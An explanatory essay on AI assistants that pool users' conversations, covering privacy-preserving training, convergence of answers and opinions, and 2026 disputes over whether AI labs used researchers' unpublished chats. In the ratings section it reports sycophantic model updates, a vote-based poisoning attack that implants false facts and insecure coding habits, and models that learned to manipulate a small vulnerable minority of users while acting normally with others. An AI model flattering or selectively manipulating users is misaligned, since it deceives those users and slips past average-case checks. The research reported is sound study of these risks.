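*DP-SelFT* (2026) reports that private fine-tuning often causes a substantial loss of quality, even when it protects only individual examples. In the Enron test, protecting single emails raised the model's perplexity from about 11 to between 14 and 16 (converted from the published error figures). Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, so lower is better. Private training also took 24 hours instead of 1.5.

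Protecting whole users is harder, and published tests use models much smaller than today's assistants. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* fine-tuned GPT-2 Medium on Enron emails with user-level protection. Because of memory limits, it trained only the last two layers and the output stage. Perplexity was between 15.7 and 16.8 across three privacy budgets, better than with two simpler private methods. All the methods compared were private, so the results don't show how much privacy protection worsened perplexity.

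For a larger model, the nearest evidence comes from VaultGemma, which was trained with a weaker guarantee that protects stretches of 1,024 tokens rather than whole users. *Protecting Private Code in IDE Autocomplete using Differential Privacy* (2026) credits Sinha and colleagues with this model and describes it as the first billion-weight language model trained privately from scratch. When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it compared the model's abilities to those of models trained without privacy protection about five years earlier.

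Models trained with differential privacy also make up more facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) found this after private fine-tuning and, to a greater extent, after private training from scratch. The noise added for privacy spreads the model's predictions over more tokens, including wrong ones. The model also learned a fact only if the fact appeared several times in the training data, and under strict privacy budgets it failed to learn even facts that appeared much more often.

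That last result is partly what an operator who pools conversations should want. A private model could learn the payroll fix from 400 employees but not the badge-log check from one. But it may learn only part of a procedure that few people have described, and confidently give the wrong steps.

Private training may reduce quality more than necessary. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* points out that it protects against an attacker who has the weights. Users of a hosted assistant, however, see only its answers. Adding protection when the model answers, instead of during training, might preserve more quality, but the operator would then have to keep the weights secret.

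### What federated learning adds

In federated learning, users' devices do part of the training. Each device downloads the current model, trains it on local text and sends back only the weight changes. A server averages the changes from many devices and sends out a new version. Google has trained next-word prediction for its Gboard keyboard this way.

The operator therefore never has to collect the raw text, which makes a leak like that of Iruda's database less likely. But the weight changes can still reveal what someone typed. Secure aggregation lets the server see only the sum of the changes from many phones. The finished model can still contain a memorized phrase, so the operator also needs differential privacy to limit what recipients can extract.

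For most AI assistants, federated learning would add little privacy. The model runs on the operator's servers, so the employee's conversation is already there before training begins. Federated learning would help more with an assistant that runs on the employee's own phone, although training a large model there is slow. Hiding individual contributions also makes malicious ones harder to detect.

### How pooled ratings change answers for everyone

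Suppose 55% of raters prefer answers that agree with them and 45% prefer answers that point out mistakes. If training favors the more popular style, the common model may learn to agree with everyone.

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o shows how hard it is to catch sycophancy before release. The company withdrew the update within days because it was so sycophantic. By OpenAI's account, a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The update did well in the company's standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behavior was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update.

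The trial was a poor safeguard because it relied on the same kind of user approval that had shaped the update. People who enjoy flattery will reward it in training and again in the trial. An operator needs at least one test that doesn't depend on what users like, such as whether the assistant still tells someone that their claim is too late.

Users can also rate dishonestly. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hilel, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) showed that one user could change a model's behavior for others using only prompts and votes. The attacker asks the model to pick at random between a false statement and a harmless one, then upvotes the false statement whenever it appears. After the operator trains on those votes, the model becomes more likely to make the false statement to people who never saw the attacker's prompt. The researchers used this to insert invented facts, fake financial news and insecure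 coding habits. They trained the models themselves, so the result doesn't show that the attack would get past a large vendor's filters.

A small group of users can cause harm without meaning to. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports simulations in which models learned to manipulate users who rewarded manipulation, even when only 2% of users were vulnerable. The models behaved normally with everyone else, so a check on average users would have missed the problem.

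Users can abuse follow-up messages in the same way as votes. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't distinguish honest feedback from an attempt to steer the model towards unsafe behavior.

Limiting each user's influence helps against both leaks and manipulation. If a system guarantees differential privacy with ε = 0.5 per user and δ = 0, one dishonest rater can raise the probability of any training outcome by a factor of at most 1.65. Someone with 20 accounts can raise it by a factor of up to about 22,000, so the operator also has to make it hard for one person to pose as many people.

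## Checking whether users' answers and views are converging

Pooling can make users more alike even if they all contribute honestly. Suppose every employee who asks how to catch payroll errors hears about the badge-log check. The assistant's answers have converged. If the employees all put the check into their reports, their work has converged too. If they come to believe that employers should use door records to check people's hours, their opinions have also converged.

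Each of these can happen without the others. An employee may paste a suggestion into a report without believing it, and two people who read the same answer may still disagree about it. Similar text is therefore weak evidence of similar opinions, especially when an AI wrote it.

*Habermolt* (2026) describes a platform where AI representatives debate on behalf of their users. Opinions that the representatives wrote without an interview with the user about the topic had an average similarity of 0.745, compared with 0.649 after an interview. In one debate, 36 of the 54 opinions written without an interview began identically. A reader could have mistaken this for agreement among the users, but the AI may only have been filling gaps in what it knew about them.

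### Measures of variety

An analyst can measure average similarity by computing an embedding of each answer, comparing every pair and averaging the scores. Identical texts score 1. The method works on any text, but the score reflects both wording and meaning. *How Did Writing Change At CHI?* (2026) cites an analysis of 880,000 texts by Sourati and colleagues, who found that language models made writing more uniform while its core content stayed the same.

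Two other measures require a person or a model to sort the answers by the idea they express. The simpler one is the share held by the commonest idea. The other is the effective number of ideas:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

Here p is the share of answers that express a given idea, and Σ sums over all the ideas. If four ways of catching payroll errors are equally common, the effective number is 4.0. If their shares are 70%, 10%, 10% and 10%, it is about 2.6, so the answers are about as varied as 2.6 equally common ideas would be.

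It is best to report both the share of the most common answer and the effective number of different answers, because the effective number depends heavily on how the analyst counts. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Time was a river in 80.5% of the answers, yet the effective number of metaphors was 6.2, because some models listed several in one answer. Among answers with a single metaphor, the river's share was only slightly higher, at 85.1%, but the effective number fell to 1.9.

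The effective number of views does not measure how far apart opinions are. It is 2 if half of a group strongly supports a policy and half strongly opposes it, and also 2 if half supports the policy strongly and half mildly. On a scale from −1 to 1, with mild support at 0.5, the variance is 1 in the first group and 0.06 in the second, so a study of opinions should report the variance as well.

### How pooling could reinforce itself

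The worry about pooling is that it creates a feedback loop:

1. The assistant gives a user an answer that is common in its pool.
2. The user adopts the answer and repeats it in later messages, ratings or documents.
3. The operator stores these or trains on them.
4. The answer now makes up more of the pool, so the assistant gives it more often.

A loop does not have to cause convergence. If the assistant gave each answer as often as it appeared in the pool, and users did the same, each answer's share would stay the same on average. The shares change systematically if the assistant or its users favor common answers.

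For example, suppose the pool holds four ideas, and the assistant's chance of giving each one is proportional to the square of its share of the pool. Suppose also that users repeat what they hear, and their conversations replace the whole pool after each round.

| Round | Commonest idea | Each of the other three | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40% | 20% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 57% | 14% | 3.2 |
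| 2 | 84% | 5% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 99% | 0.4% | 1.1 |

Real pools change much more slowly, and users bring ideas of their own. But even a loop with no bias toward any idea can lose rare ideas by chance. *RAG Collapse* (Druck and Smith, 2026) compares this to rolling a die ten times, never getting a 2, and then reweighting the die to match those rolls, so that it can never land on 2 again.

With opinions, the loop can also make people too confident. Suppose a hundred employees each slightly suspect that the payroll system undercounts overtime. The assistant combines their suspicions and tells each of them that this is probably true. An employee who takes this as independent confirmation is counting their own suspicion twice. As employees become surer and tell the assistant so, it gives everyone an even more confident answer.

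Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turn this into a mathematical model. Users keep gathering evidence of their own, but the group still settles on a false belief if

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

N − 1 is the number of users. λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user's stated belief, and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI's. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 users, the group locks in if both values are just above 0.1. Below the threshold, everyone eventually reaches the truth.

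The low threshold depends on the AI becoming more confident with every user it hears from. If the AI expressed only as much confidence as one typical user, λ₁ would be 1/(N − 1), and lock-in would require users to trust the AI more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues also acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, and that fact-checking works against lock-in. The model is most useful as another reason not to count repetitions of the assistant's own answers as independent confirmation.

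### Similar answers from models

The best-known study of similar outputs, *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), doesn't involve pooling. Jiang, Chai and colleagues gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real chats, collected 50 answers per request from each model, and reported detailed results for 25 models. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity of 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from the same company wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

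These scores are much higher than the 0.1 to 0.2 that Jiang and colleagues found for randomly paired answers, partly because those random pairs mostly answered different requests. The revised version of *Artificial Hivemind* warns that they are not a matched baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues compared answers that expressed different ideas in response to the same request. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% of them scored above 0.8. The original pairs passed 0.8 two to three times as often, so some convergence remains, but much less than the comparison with random pairs suggests.

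Nobody has yet shown that people would give more varied answers to these requests. "Time is a river" is one of the oldest human metaphors, so the models may just be reflecting a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison, but suspected that AI had written most of them.

Druck and Smith's experiment is closer to a shared memory. A model answered a question using web pages, then expanded its answer into an article. The researchers put the article among the pages and asked again. In 79.6% of 1,528 simulations, the model ended up giving essentially the same answer every time. When asked about the best streamers on the video site Twitch, the model gave ten differing answers at the start. After five rounds, all ten answers named exactly the same people and left out some streamers who had often appeared at first. In nine repeat runs, different streamers remained.

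The answers didn't collapse when the researchers left out the model's own articles. One such article could be enough to start a collapse, because the model cited its own writing more often than other pages. A shared memory that stores the assistant's answers could have the same weakness. But no users took part, so nobody corrected or added answers, and the published rate is probably much higher than it would be in a working product.

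Popularity counts can have a similar effect. In the Music Lab experiment, people chose songs in several separate online markets, where they could see how often earlier visitors had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different markets. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated this with AI agents, which read the titles and lyrics of 48 new songs. Compared with choosing independently, seeing earlier recommendations shifted the agents' choices about nine times as much as seeing download counts had shifted people's. The comparison is rough, because people listened to the music. More capable models were less prone to herding, and GPT-5 came close to the human result when songs appeared in order of popularity.

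### Similar work from people

Several experiments show that people's work can converge when they use the same assistant. *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (2026) describes a study by Doshi and Hauser in which AI-generated ideas made different writers' stories more alike. Each writer still had a good reason to use the ideas, because they improved the rated creativity of individual stories.

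Training a model on pooled human ratings may reduce variety in what people write with it. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) describes an experiment by Padmakumar and He. People wrote argumentative essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a version that OpenAI had tuned using human feedback. Essays became more alike with InstructGPT but not with the basic model. This is only a hint, because the two models also differed in how readily they followed instructions, and the ratings didn't come from the writers.

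The assistant's role also matters. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people came up with an idea and then refined it with an AI. The researchers measured how far each idea was from the average of all the initial ideas. This distance fell by 0.09 when the AI led the work and by 0.03 when it made suggestions, but rose by 0.07 when it asked questions. The analysis was exploratory, but it suggests that the payroll assistant could help without narrowing the range of ideas by first asking, "What records do you already have?"

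People can also recover some variety themselves. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments in which participants with a reason to be original wrote more varied stories with AI help. Much of the recovered variety came from edits they made without the AI. In one of the studies, they also spent up to 50% more time writing prompts. But people with more AI experience tended to stay closer to its suggestions, so the problem may not fade as users get used to these tools.

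Decisions, like text, can converge. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), conversations with an AI moved people's choices closer together across 30 tasks. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected a different result, perhaps because an assistant that flatters everyone seems more likely to make people's choices diverge.

These participants all used the same model, but it didn't learn from them during the experiment. The results show that a shared assistant can make people's work more similar, but not whether pooling would increase the effect.

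### Similar opinions

The best evidence on the size of opinion effects is *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026). The researchers built a chatbot and had 3,160 American voters use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, some participants got a version that quietly argued against their view on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the topic came up naturally. The others used a normal version, and some of them had one openly persuasive conversation about the policy at the end.

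Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for basic income by 1 percentage point, with an uncertainty range (−1.6 to 3.7 points) that includes zero. The single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The covert version had less effect partly because it rarely had a chance to argue. After five weeks, only a third of its users had seen basic income mentioned. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to the chatbot for everyone, but 40% of the covert group still never saw a mention.

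This is reassuring about opinions that slip into unrelated answers, but less so about questions that users ask directly. In a separate test, the researchers told participants to discuss social media with a chatbot that either presented it favorably or was balanced. The favorable version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, about five times as much as eight weeks of covert argument, and a shift of 0.10 remained three weeks later. A pool that biased the answer to a common question might have an effect closer to this one.

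Neither test involved pooling. The covert chatbot also argued against each person's own view, whereas an assistant using pooled memory would more often repeat the majority's view. It would tell people in the majority what they already believed, while repeatedly giving people in the minority the same objection.

### Tests of the loop

Qiu and colleagues simulated the whole loop with 100 AI agents in place of users. Each agent held an opinion, scored from 0 to 1, on a question from an online debate forum, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. A central AI read all the opinions and sent back a summary. The agents treated the summary as expert advice and revised their opinions. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the scale. In one case, the average opinion rose from a balanced 0.5 to about 0.9.

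Some of this convergence may come from the models rather than the loop. Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026), in *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, separated the two by running the same 25 agents in groups and alone. The solo agents, which reread only their own earlier statements, still lost an average of 44% of their variance over ten rounds. Groups ended with less variance than the same agents alone in 98 of 108 comparisons. In 53 of these runs, every agent that held a position ended on the same side. Interaction increased convergence, but a study without the solo runs would have greatly overstated its effect.

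Both experiments used small models and no people. Real employees have pay slips, friends and firm convictions that don't depend on the assistant's latest summary.

Qiu and colleagues analyzed 837,989 conversations from WildChat, a year-long record of people using ChatGPT through another website. They measured the variety of ideas about morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward after each of three model updates. Over the whole year, however, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5 Turbo. Among the heaviest users, estimated variety fell on all six measures, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

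These results can't show that pooling was responsible. A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training on newer conversations, and people may have changed what they used it for at the same time. Qiu and colleagues call for randomized trials.

The table shows what each kind of study can tell an operator about pooling.

| Study | Real people? | Does earlier input change later answers? | What it measures |
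|---|---|---|---|
| Jiang and colleagues | No | No | Models' answers |
| Writing and idea experiments | Yes | No | People's work |
| Velez and colleagues | Yes | No | Opinions |
| Druck and Smith | No | Yes, the model's own answers | Models' answers |
| Qiu and colleagues, simulation | No | Yes | Simulated opinions |
| Qiu and colleagues, WildChat | Yes | Possibly, through training | Ideas in users' messages |
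| *Learning from Others, Acting for You* | No | Yes, through shared memory | Success at tasks |

None of them combines real users, a pool that is known to learn from those users, and a measure of convergence.

### When convergence helps, and when personal memory is worse

Convergence on a correct fact is good. If every employee learns to void the old line on the payroll form, the effective number of answers is 1.0 and everyone gets paid. An operator should therefore measure accuracy on questions with a right answer, and variety only on questions with several good answers.

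Even good answers can be too uniform. If every team relies on the badge-log check, the company will catch missing hours but not wrong pay rates that a different check would find.

Defenders of pooling can also point out that purely personal memory narrows answers too. *MemBubble* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested this by sampling ten answers to each of 1,000 open-ended requests, which were paired with preferences from real conversations. For example, a user who had complained about immigration asked for local news, and the assistant could have suggested many kinds of story. All ten answers were essentially the same for about 6% of requests without memory, and for an average of 34% with five memory systems.

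Giving the model the full conversation history caused almost no loss of variety on average. The narrowing seems to come from how memory systems extract a few preferences and give them to the model, so better design could reduce it. Tan and colleagues also measured variety for one user at a time. If memory pushes each user towards different answers, users as a whole may stay just as varied.

Personal memory can also reinforce mistakes. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports that models with memory systems agreed with users' misconceptions more often than models that only read the chat history. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) links memory profiles to more agreement, though not in every model.

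An assistant that agrees with someone may not make them more certain. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, people discussed political issues with an AI instructed to strengthen or weaken their views. The conversations reduced people's confidence in their views, in some cases for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that they increased it.

Personal memory is the safer default for opinions, provided that the assistant still challenges the user's mistakes. Qiu and colleagues argue that personalization replaces one large echo chamber with many small ones, but their formula implies that the small ones are harder to create. With a single user, N − 1 is 1, so an echo chamber forms only if the user or the AI trusts the other more than itself. A user's false belief is also easier to correct if other people haven't adopted it.

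### Keeping variety in a pool

The simplest remedy is to pool procedures but not opinions. The assistant can share how to correct the form without sharing what employees think of the payroll department. Keeping preferences private also improved ShareMem's performance. But many procedures reflect a choice of method, so sharing "catch errors with badge logs" could still crowd out other methods.

An operator can slow convergence by storing what users did and whether it worked, instead of the assistant's own answers. This should weaken the loop that Druck and Smith found, although they didn't test it. Hashemi and colleagues' results also suggest leaving out popularity counts, or at least not sorting by them. When sorting was added, choices moved further from independent ones in 12 of the 13 models.

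Keeping minority entries is harder, because minimum group sizes remove unusual ideas first and partial pooling tends to serve unusual users worst. Fadel and colleagues tried three methods of protecting minority positions in their groups of agents. The one that preserved the most variance merged near-duplicate arguments, told agents that the number of arguments was not a reason to agree, and brought back earlier arguments for a side that had almost disappeared. However, all three methods mostly delayed the loss of variance by about one round.

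Giving minority views extra weight can also do harm. Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, model an AI that learns from people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. Extra weight for a minority improves the group's final belief when the minority and majority mix moderately. When they rarely mix, this feedback can amplify the minority's errors. An operator can avoid choosing weights by showing the main alternatives side by side, without suggesting that they are equally popular.

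Acemoglu and colleagues also favor several small pools, each limited to a topic or community. In their model, these pools improve learning in every setting considered, but replacing them with one global pool worsens learning on at least one topic. If a global AI updates too quickly, no set of weights reliably improves learning. This is some reason for caution about rapid training cycles like Cursor's. However, the model is about accuracy rather than variety, since everyone in it ends up agreeing with or without AI. Nobody in it receives new evidence after the start, either.

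Another approach is to vary the assistant's answers as it generates them. Schaeffer and colleagues asked for metaphors in five different ways, such as telling the model to avoid what most models would write. With the most effective wordings, the share of classifiable answers that used the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose from 3.3 to 4.0, a change too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were still good.

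Users may welcome more unusual answers. In *Seeing the Hivemind* (2026), only one of 16 participants preferred a standard setup to one that steered away from the consensus. The participants regularly used AI for creative work, so the result is weak evidence about what users want for tasks such as correcting a payroll form.

Even a varied list can become a new consensus if every user sees it. The assistants themselves may need to differ. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) reports that more diverse AI agents, together with closer interaction between people and AI, can help preserve variety across users.

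Keeping a group of users out of the pool lets the operator see what is being lost, though it doesn't preserve variety among the other users. This group also supplies ideas that the pool hasn't influenced. If 15% of the group suggest comparing pay slips with coworkers and nobody in the pooled group does, the operator knows which idea to bring back.

### A trial that would isolate pooling

A trial should give everyone the same model and randomly assign workplaces, not individuals, to one of three versions. Otherwise, colleagues using different versions would tell each other what they had learned from the pool.

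| Version | What the assistant can use |
|---|---|
| Personal | The user's own memory |
| Fixed pool | The user's own memory, plus entries collected from other people before the trial |
| Growing pool | The same, plus new entries from participants in that pool |

Comparing the fixed pool with personal memory shows the effect of reading other people's entries, and comparing the growing pool with the fixed one shows the effect of the feedback loop. To measure the effect of training rather than shared memory, the operator would have to train separate copies of the model, including one on conversations from outside the trial.

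The trial also needs several separate growing pools, as in Music Lab. If eight pools all settle on the badge-log check, it may simply be the best method, or the one the model tends to suggest anyway. If each settles on a different method, early entries probably decided the outcome. With only one pool, an operator couldn't distinguish between these explanations.

Researchers would measure the three kinds of convergence separately. They would ask each version of the assistant the same open-ended questions, collect proposals that employees wrote with its help, and survey opinions before and after. They should compare equal numbers of answers from each group, because a larger sample tends to contain more rare ideas. They should also include some questions with a right answer, because a pool that reduces variety might also make people better informed.

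Participants have to answer the opinion survey without an assistant, or it will measure the model's views. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026) describes an experiment that stopped participants from switching browser tabs or opening new windows. This doesn't stop someone from using an assistant on a phone, but it makes cheating less convenient.

Detecting a small effect on opinion would require a large trial. Velez and colleagues had 2,566 people in their main comparison. With similar precision, a trial would need about 37,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-percentage-point shift on a yes-or-no question. About 5,600 would be enough if it used their full opinion scale, on which the covert chatbot's effect was 0.034 standard deviations. Both figures assume that participants don't influence one another, but members of a growing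 pool do, so the trial would need more people, spread over more pools.

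## Investigating whether a user's work reached someone else

A trial can measure the effect of pooling on thousands of users, but it can't show whether one user's idea reached somebody else. Suppose the employee describes the badge-log check to a public assistant in March, and in May the assistant's company launches a payroll product that compares timesheets with door records. The company may have got the idea from the chat, or its staff may have thought of it independently. The employee knows only that the chat came before the launch and that the two ideas look alike.

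At least three times in 2026, researchers discussed unpublished work with an AI company's assistant before the company announced a similar result from its own AI. None of them has shown, or claims to have shown, that the company used their material.

### The Navier–Stokes proof

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each worth $1 million, asks whether a fluid that starts out moving smoothly can reach infinite speed under these equations. Mathematicians call this blowup. On September 8, OpenAI published a proof that blowup can happen if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

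The mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic had been working on the same problem for about a year. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. May Have Solved a Longstanding Math Problem With a Million-Dollar Prize* quotes Buckmaster as saying they had put "all our drafts for the whole of this project" into Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. He also said he didn't know whether OpenAI had used their data and that he wasn't accusing anyone.

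| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 15 | Buckmaster and Alpöge prove blowup for the Euler equations, a simpler relative of Navier–Stokes, with an outside force |
| August 28 | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| September 1 | OpenAI hears a rumor that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets its agents to work on all the open ones |
| September 3 | Buckmaster emails a mathematician at OpenAI about the rumor, without describing the method |
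| September 5 | OpenAI's agents find the Navier–Stokes proof |
| September 6 | OpenAI finishes checking the proof by computer and talks to Buckmaster |
| September 7 | Buckmaster announces the pair's results |
| September 8 | OpenAI announces its proof, 12 hours later by Quanta Magazine's count |

The August 15 and September 3 entries are based on Buckmaster's account. The dates of OpenAI's work come from its *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), which confirms that the rumor prompted the effort and that the rumor turned out to be about Buckmaster and Alpöge. OpenAI also attributes the timing to a jump in the new model's performance.

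The content of the rumor matters a lot. A company that heard only "Someone has solved it" would learn that the problem is worth an enormous amount of computing, but not how to proceed. Hearing "They solved it by adding a force" would have narrowed the search. OpenAI reports giving separate groups of agents all four official versions of the problem, two without a force and two with one. Buckmaster was suspicious when he heard that the proof used a force, because he knew of almost nobody else taking that route.

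The results overlap only partly. The pair proved blowup for the Euler equations with an outside force, while OpenAI's agents proved it without one. Sébastien Bubeck, a mathematician at OpenAI, said the agents had solved the Euler problem by totally different means, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. But the same article reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a method similar to the pair's. Two other mathematicians, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, had developed that method, and Buckmaster credits them with the basic idea.

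In its first statement, OpenAI said that neither its researchers nor its agents had seen the pair's work before its release, and that they had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It added that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products had helped improve its models, though it called this unlikely. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes this as an admission of a possible indirect connection.

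On the evening of September 9, OpenAI gave *The New York Times* a much firmer statement, which Smithsonian Magazine also quotes. The company said "categorically" that nothing Buckmaster had typed into Codex in the previous two months could have influenced the system, even through training.

Both statements can be true. OpenAI may have checked its records in between, or it may train only on conversations that are more than two months old. But the later statement is also narrower, covering one person, one product and two months of a project that took about a year. Those two months include August 15, so the statement covers what were probably the most valuable drafts, but not the earlier ones or anything Alpöge typed.

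### Andreas Thom's two questions

In mathematics, a group is a collection of reversible operations, such as the rotations of a cube. Roughly speaking, a group is sofic if shuffles of a finite set of objects can approximate it as closely as anyone likes. For years nobody could find a group that wasn't sofic. At the end of July 2026, OpenAI circulated a proof that one exists.

Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, found that a crucial step in the model's proof used a theory he had developed with Gábor Kun and published in 2019. Thom (2026) recalls in *On the existence of non-sofic groups* that he was pleased at first. He was also curious, because most specialists had considered other approaches more promising, and he and a colleague had spent months discussing this one with ChatGPT. He asked OpenAI whether those conversations had been in the training data and whether the model could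 access them while working on the proof.

Mark Sellke, a researcher at OpenAI, replied, "Regarding your conversations with ChatGPT: that did not happen." Thom says this was the whole answer to that part of his email. He accepted it until September, when he read OpenAI's first statement about Navier–Stokes, which treated direct access and training as separate matters, as his email had. Thom now can't tell whether Sellke meant to deny both or only direct access, and he calls the answer materially misleading whatever Sellke intended.

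Thom had switched off model training on June 29, about a month before the proof appeared. The setting applies only to later conversations, so it leaves open what happened to the earlier months of discussion. He acknowledges that because his techniques were public, their use is not evidence that his chats influenced the model. He wants the basis for OpenAI's denial: the relevant privacy settings, the datasets and model versions, and an explanation of what "de-identified data" includes. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* (2026) reported on September 10 that OpenAI had not publicly addressed his posts.

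### The enzyme system and the Copenhagen team

The third dispute is about biology. CRISPR is a bacterial defense system, identifiable by its repeated DNA sequences, that scientists have adapted to edit genes. On September 23, Anthropic announced that Claude agents had found similar repeats near certain reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the pattern is in the genetic code of viruses.

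A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, pointed out that he and his colleagues had been studying related enzymes since 2022. They had used Claude for their research and shared unpublished material with it. Zhang Jiaxin (2026), in *AI开始“抢跑”，科研规则面临新考验* (roughly, "AI starts jumping the gun"), reports that the two findings clearly overlap, including in the repeats and some associated molecules. Mestre said he couldn't determine whether his team's work had influenced Anthropic's. He did not allege deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

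Anthropic replied that it hadn't known of any research describing the same finding, and that Claude's own contribution was recognizing that the enzymes belong to a larger system. It said it had not trained Claude on users' transcripts, and that its biology team can't access them.

This is a clearer denial than Sellke's because it covers both training and access. But since 2025, Anthropic's consumer terms have allowed the company to train on chats unless the user opts out. An investigator would want to know which versions of Claude and which kinds of account the statement covers, and whether "transcripts" includes summaries and ratings made from them.

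### Six explanations for a similar result

The table sets out what is publicly known about each possible route.

| Explanation | Navier–Stokes | Non-sofic group | Enzyme system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff read the user's work | OpenAI denies it | Sellke's answer appears to deny it | Anthropic says its biology team has no access |
| Agents retrieved it while working | OpenAI denies it | Sellke's answer appears to deny it | Anthropic has denied staff access and training, which are different routes |
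| The company trained a model on it | OpenAI first couldn't rule it out, then denied it for two months of one user's prompts | Unclear whether Sellke's answer covers this | Anthropic denies it |
| Staff heard about it from other people | OpenAI confirms a rumor, but not that it revealed a method | Neither side mentions a rumor | Anthropic says it knew of no such research |
| Both sides used the same published sources | Both could draw on Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa | The proof uses Kun and Thom's 2019 work | The agents searched existing DNA sequences |
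| The AI found it independently | This is OpenAI's account | Possible | This is Anthropic's account |

More than one explanation can be true. A rumor could have persuaded OpenAI to try the problem, published papers could have supplied the method, and the agents could still have done most of the mathematics themselves. Investigators should therefore ask how much each route contributed, as well as whether it was possible.

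The first explanation also covers people outside the research team. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Hired Contractors To Review ChatGPT Chats* (2026) describes Project Lily, in which contractors review real ChatGPT conversations. Summaries from a user's memory can give the contractors extra context even after OpenAI has removed the username. A denial that covers only the scientists on a project does not rule out someone else having passed an idea on.

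Searching the researcher's own account isn't always enough either. Zhang Jiaxin cites a warning in the *Financial Times* that outside reviewers may upload confidential grant applications to an AI model for help assessing them, which the Wellcome Trust and some other funders prohibit. A scientist's unpublished idea could therefore be in a company's records under a reviewer's name, even if the scientist has never used an assistant.

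### Why similar results prove little

Similarity is strong evidence of copying only if it would be unlikely without copying. Bayes' rule puts this in numbers:

odds of copying after seeing the similarity = odds before × P(similar, if copied) ÷ P(similar, if not copied)

Suppose an investigator starts with a 10% probability that the payroll company used the employee's chat. If a similar product would be 90% likely with copying and 60% likely without it, the likelihood ratio is 1.5 and the probability rises only to 14%. Now suppose the product contains an odd mistake from the employee's chat, such as treating the loading-dock door as an entrance. If that mistake would be 50% likely with copying and 1% likely without it, the ratio is 50 and the mistake on its own raises the probability from 10% to 85%. An investigator should look for shared mistakes, unusual notation and arbitrary choices, which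 are much stronger evidence than a shared conclusion.

All three disputes involve similarities that have other plausible causes. Thom's theory had been in print for seven years. OpenAI's agents could consult a stored copy of the internet, and the Millennium problem is one of the best-known questions in mathematics. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist at the AI safety organization Resolution, argues that published work is enough for AI agents to keep making discoveries without anyone's private data. Zhang Jiaxin reports his prediction that scientists may repeatedly find that an AI has made a discovery before them.

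Coincidences also become common when many people use the same assistants. If 300 researchers have each discussed unpublished work with a chatbot, and each has a 1% chance of seeing a lab announce something similar for unrelated reasons, an average of three will see it happen. These numbers are invented, but surely far more than 300 researchers use chatbots.

How the AI came to ask the question may be a better clue than how it answered. Sara Hooker, a co-founder of the AI company Adaption, thinks agents are still poor at coming up with the questions that drive discovery. If so, an investigator in the enzyme case should ask who chose that family of enzymes, and when. An investigator would learn less by asking this about Navier–Stokes, which the Clay Mathematics Institute put on its list of Millennium Prize Problems in 2000.

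Differences between two results don't rule out a connection, either. A model could learn a technique from someone's drafts and apply it to another version of the problem. OpenAI correctly points out that its Euler result has no outside force and the pair's does, which makes it less plausible that the result was simply copied. It is much weaker evidence on whether the drafts helped a model in a general way.

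### Why a membership test on one conversation is weak

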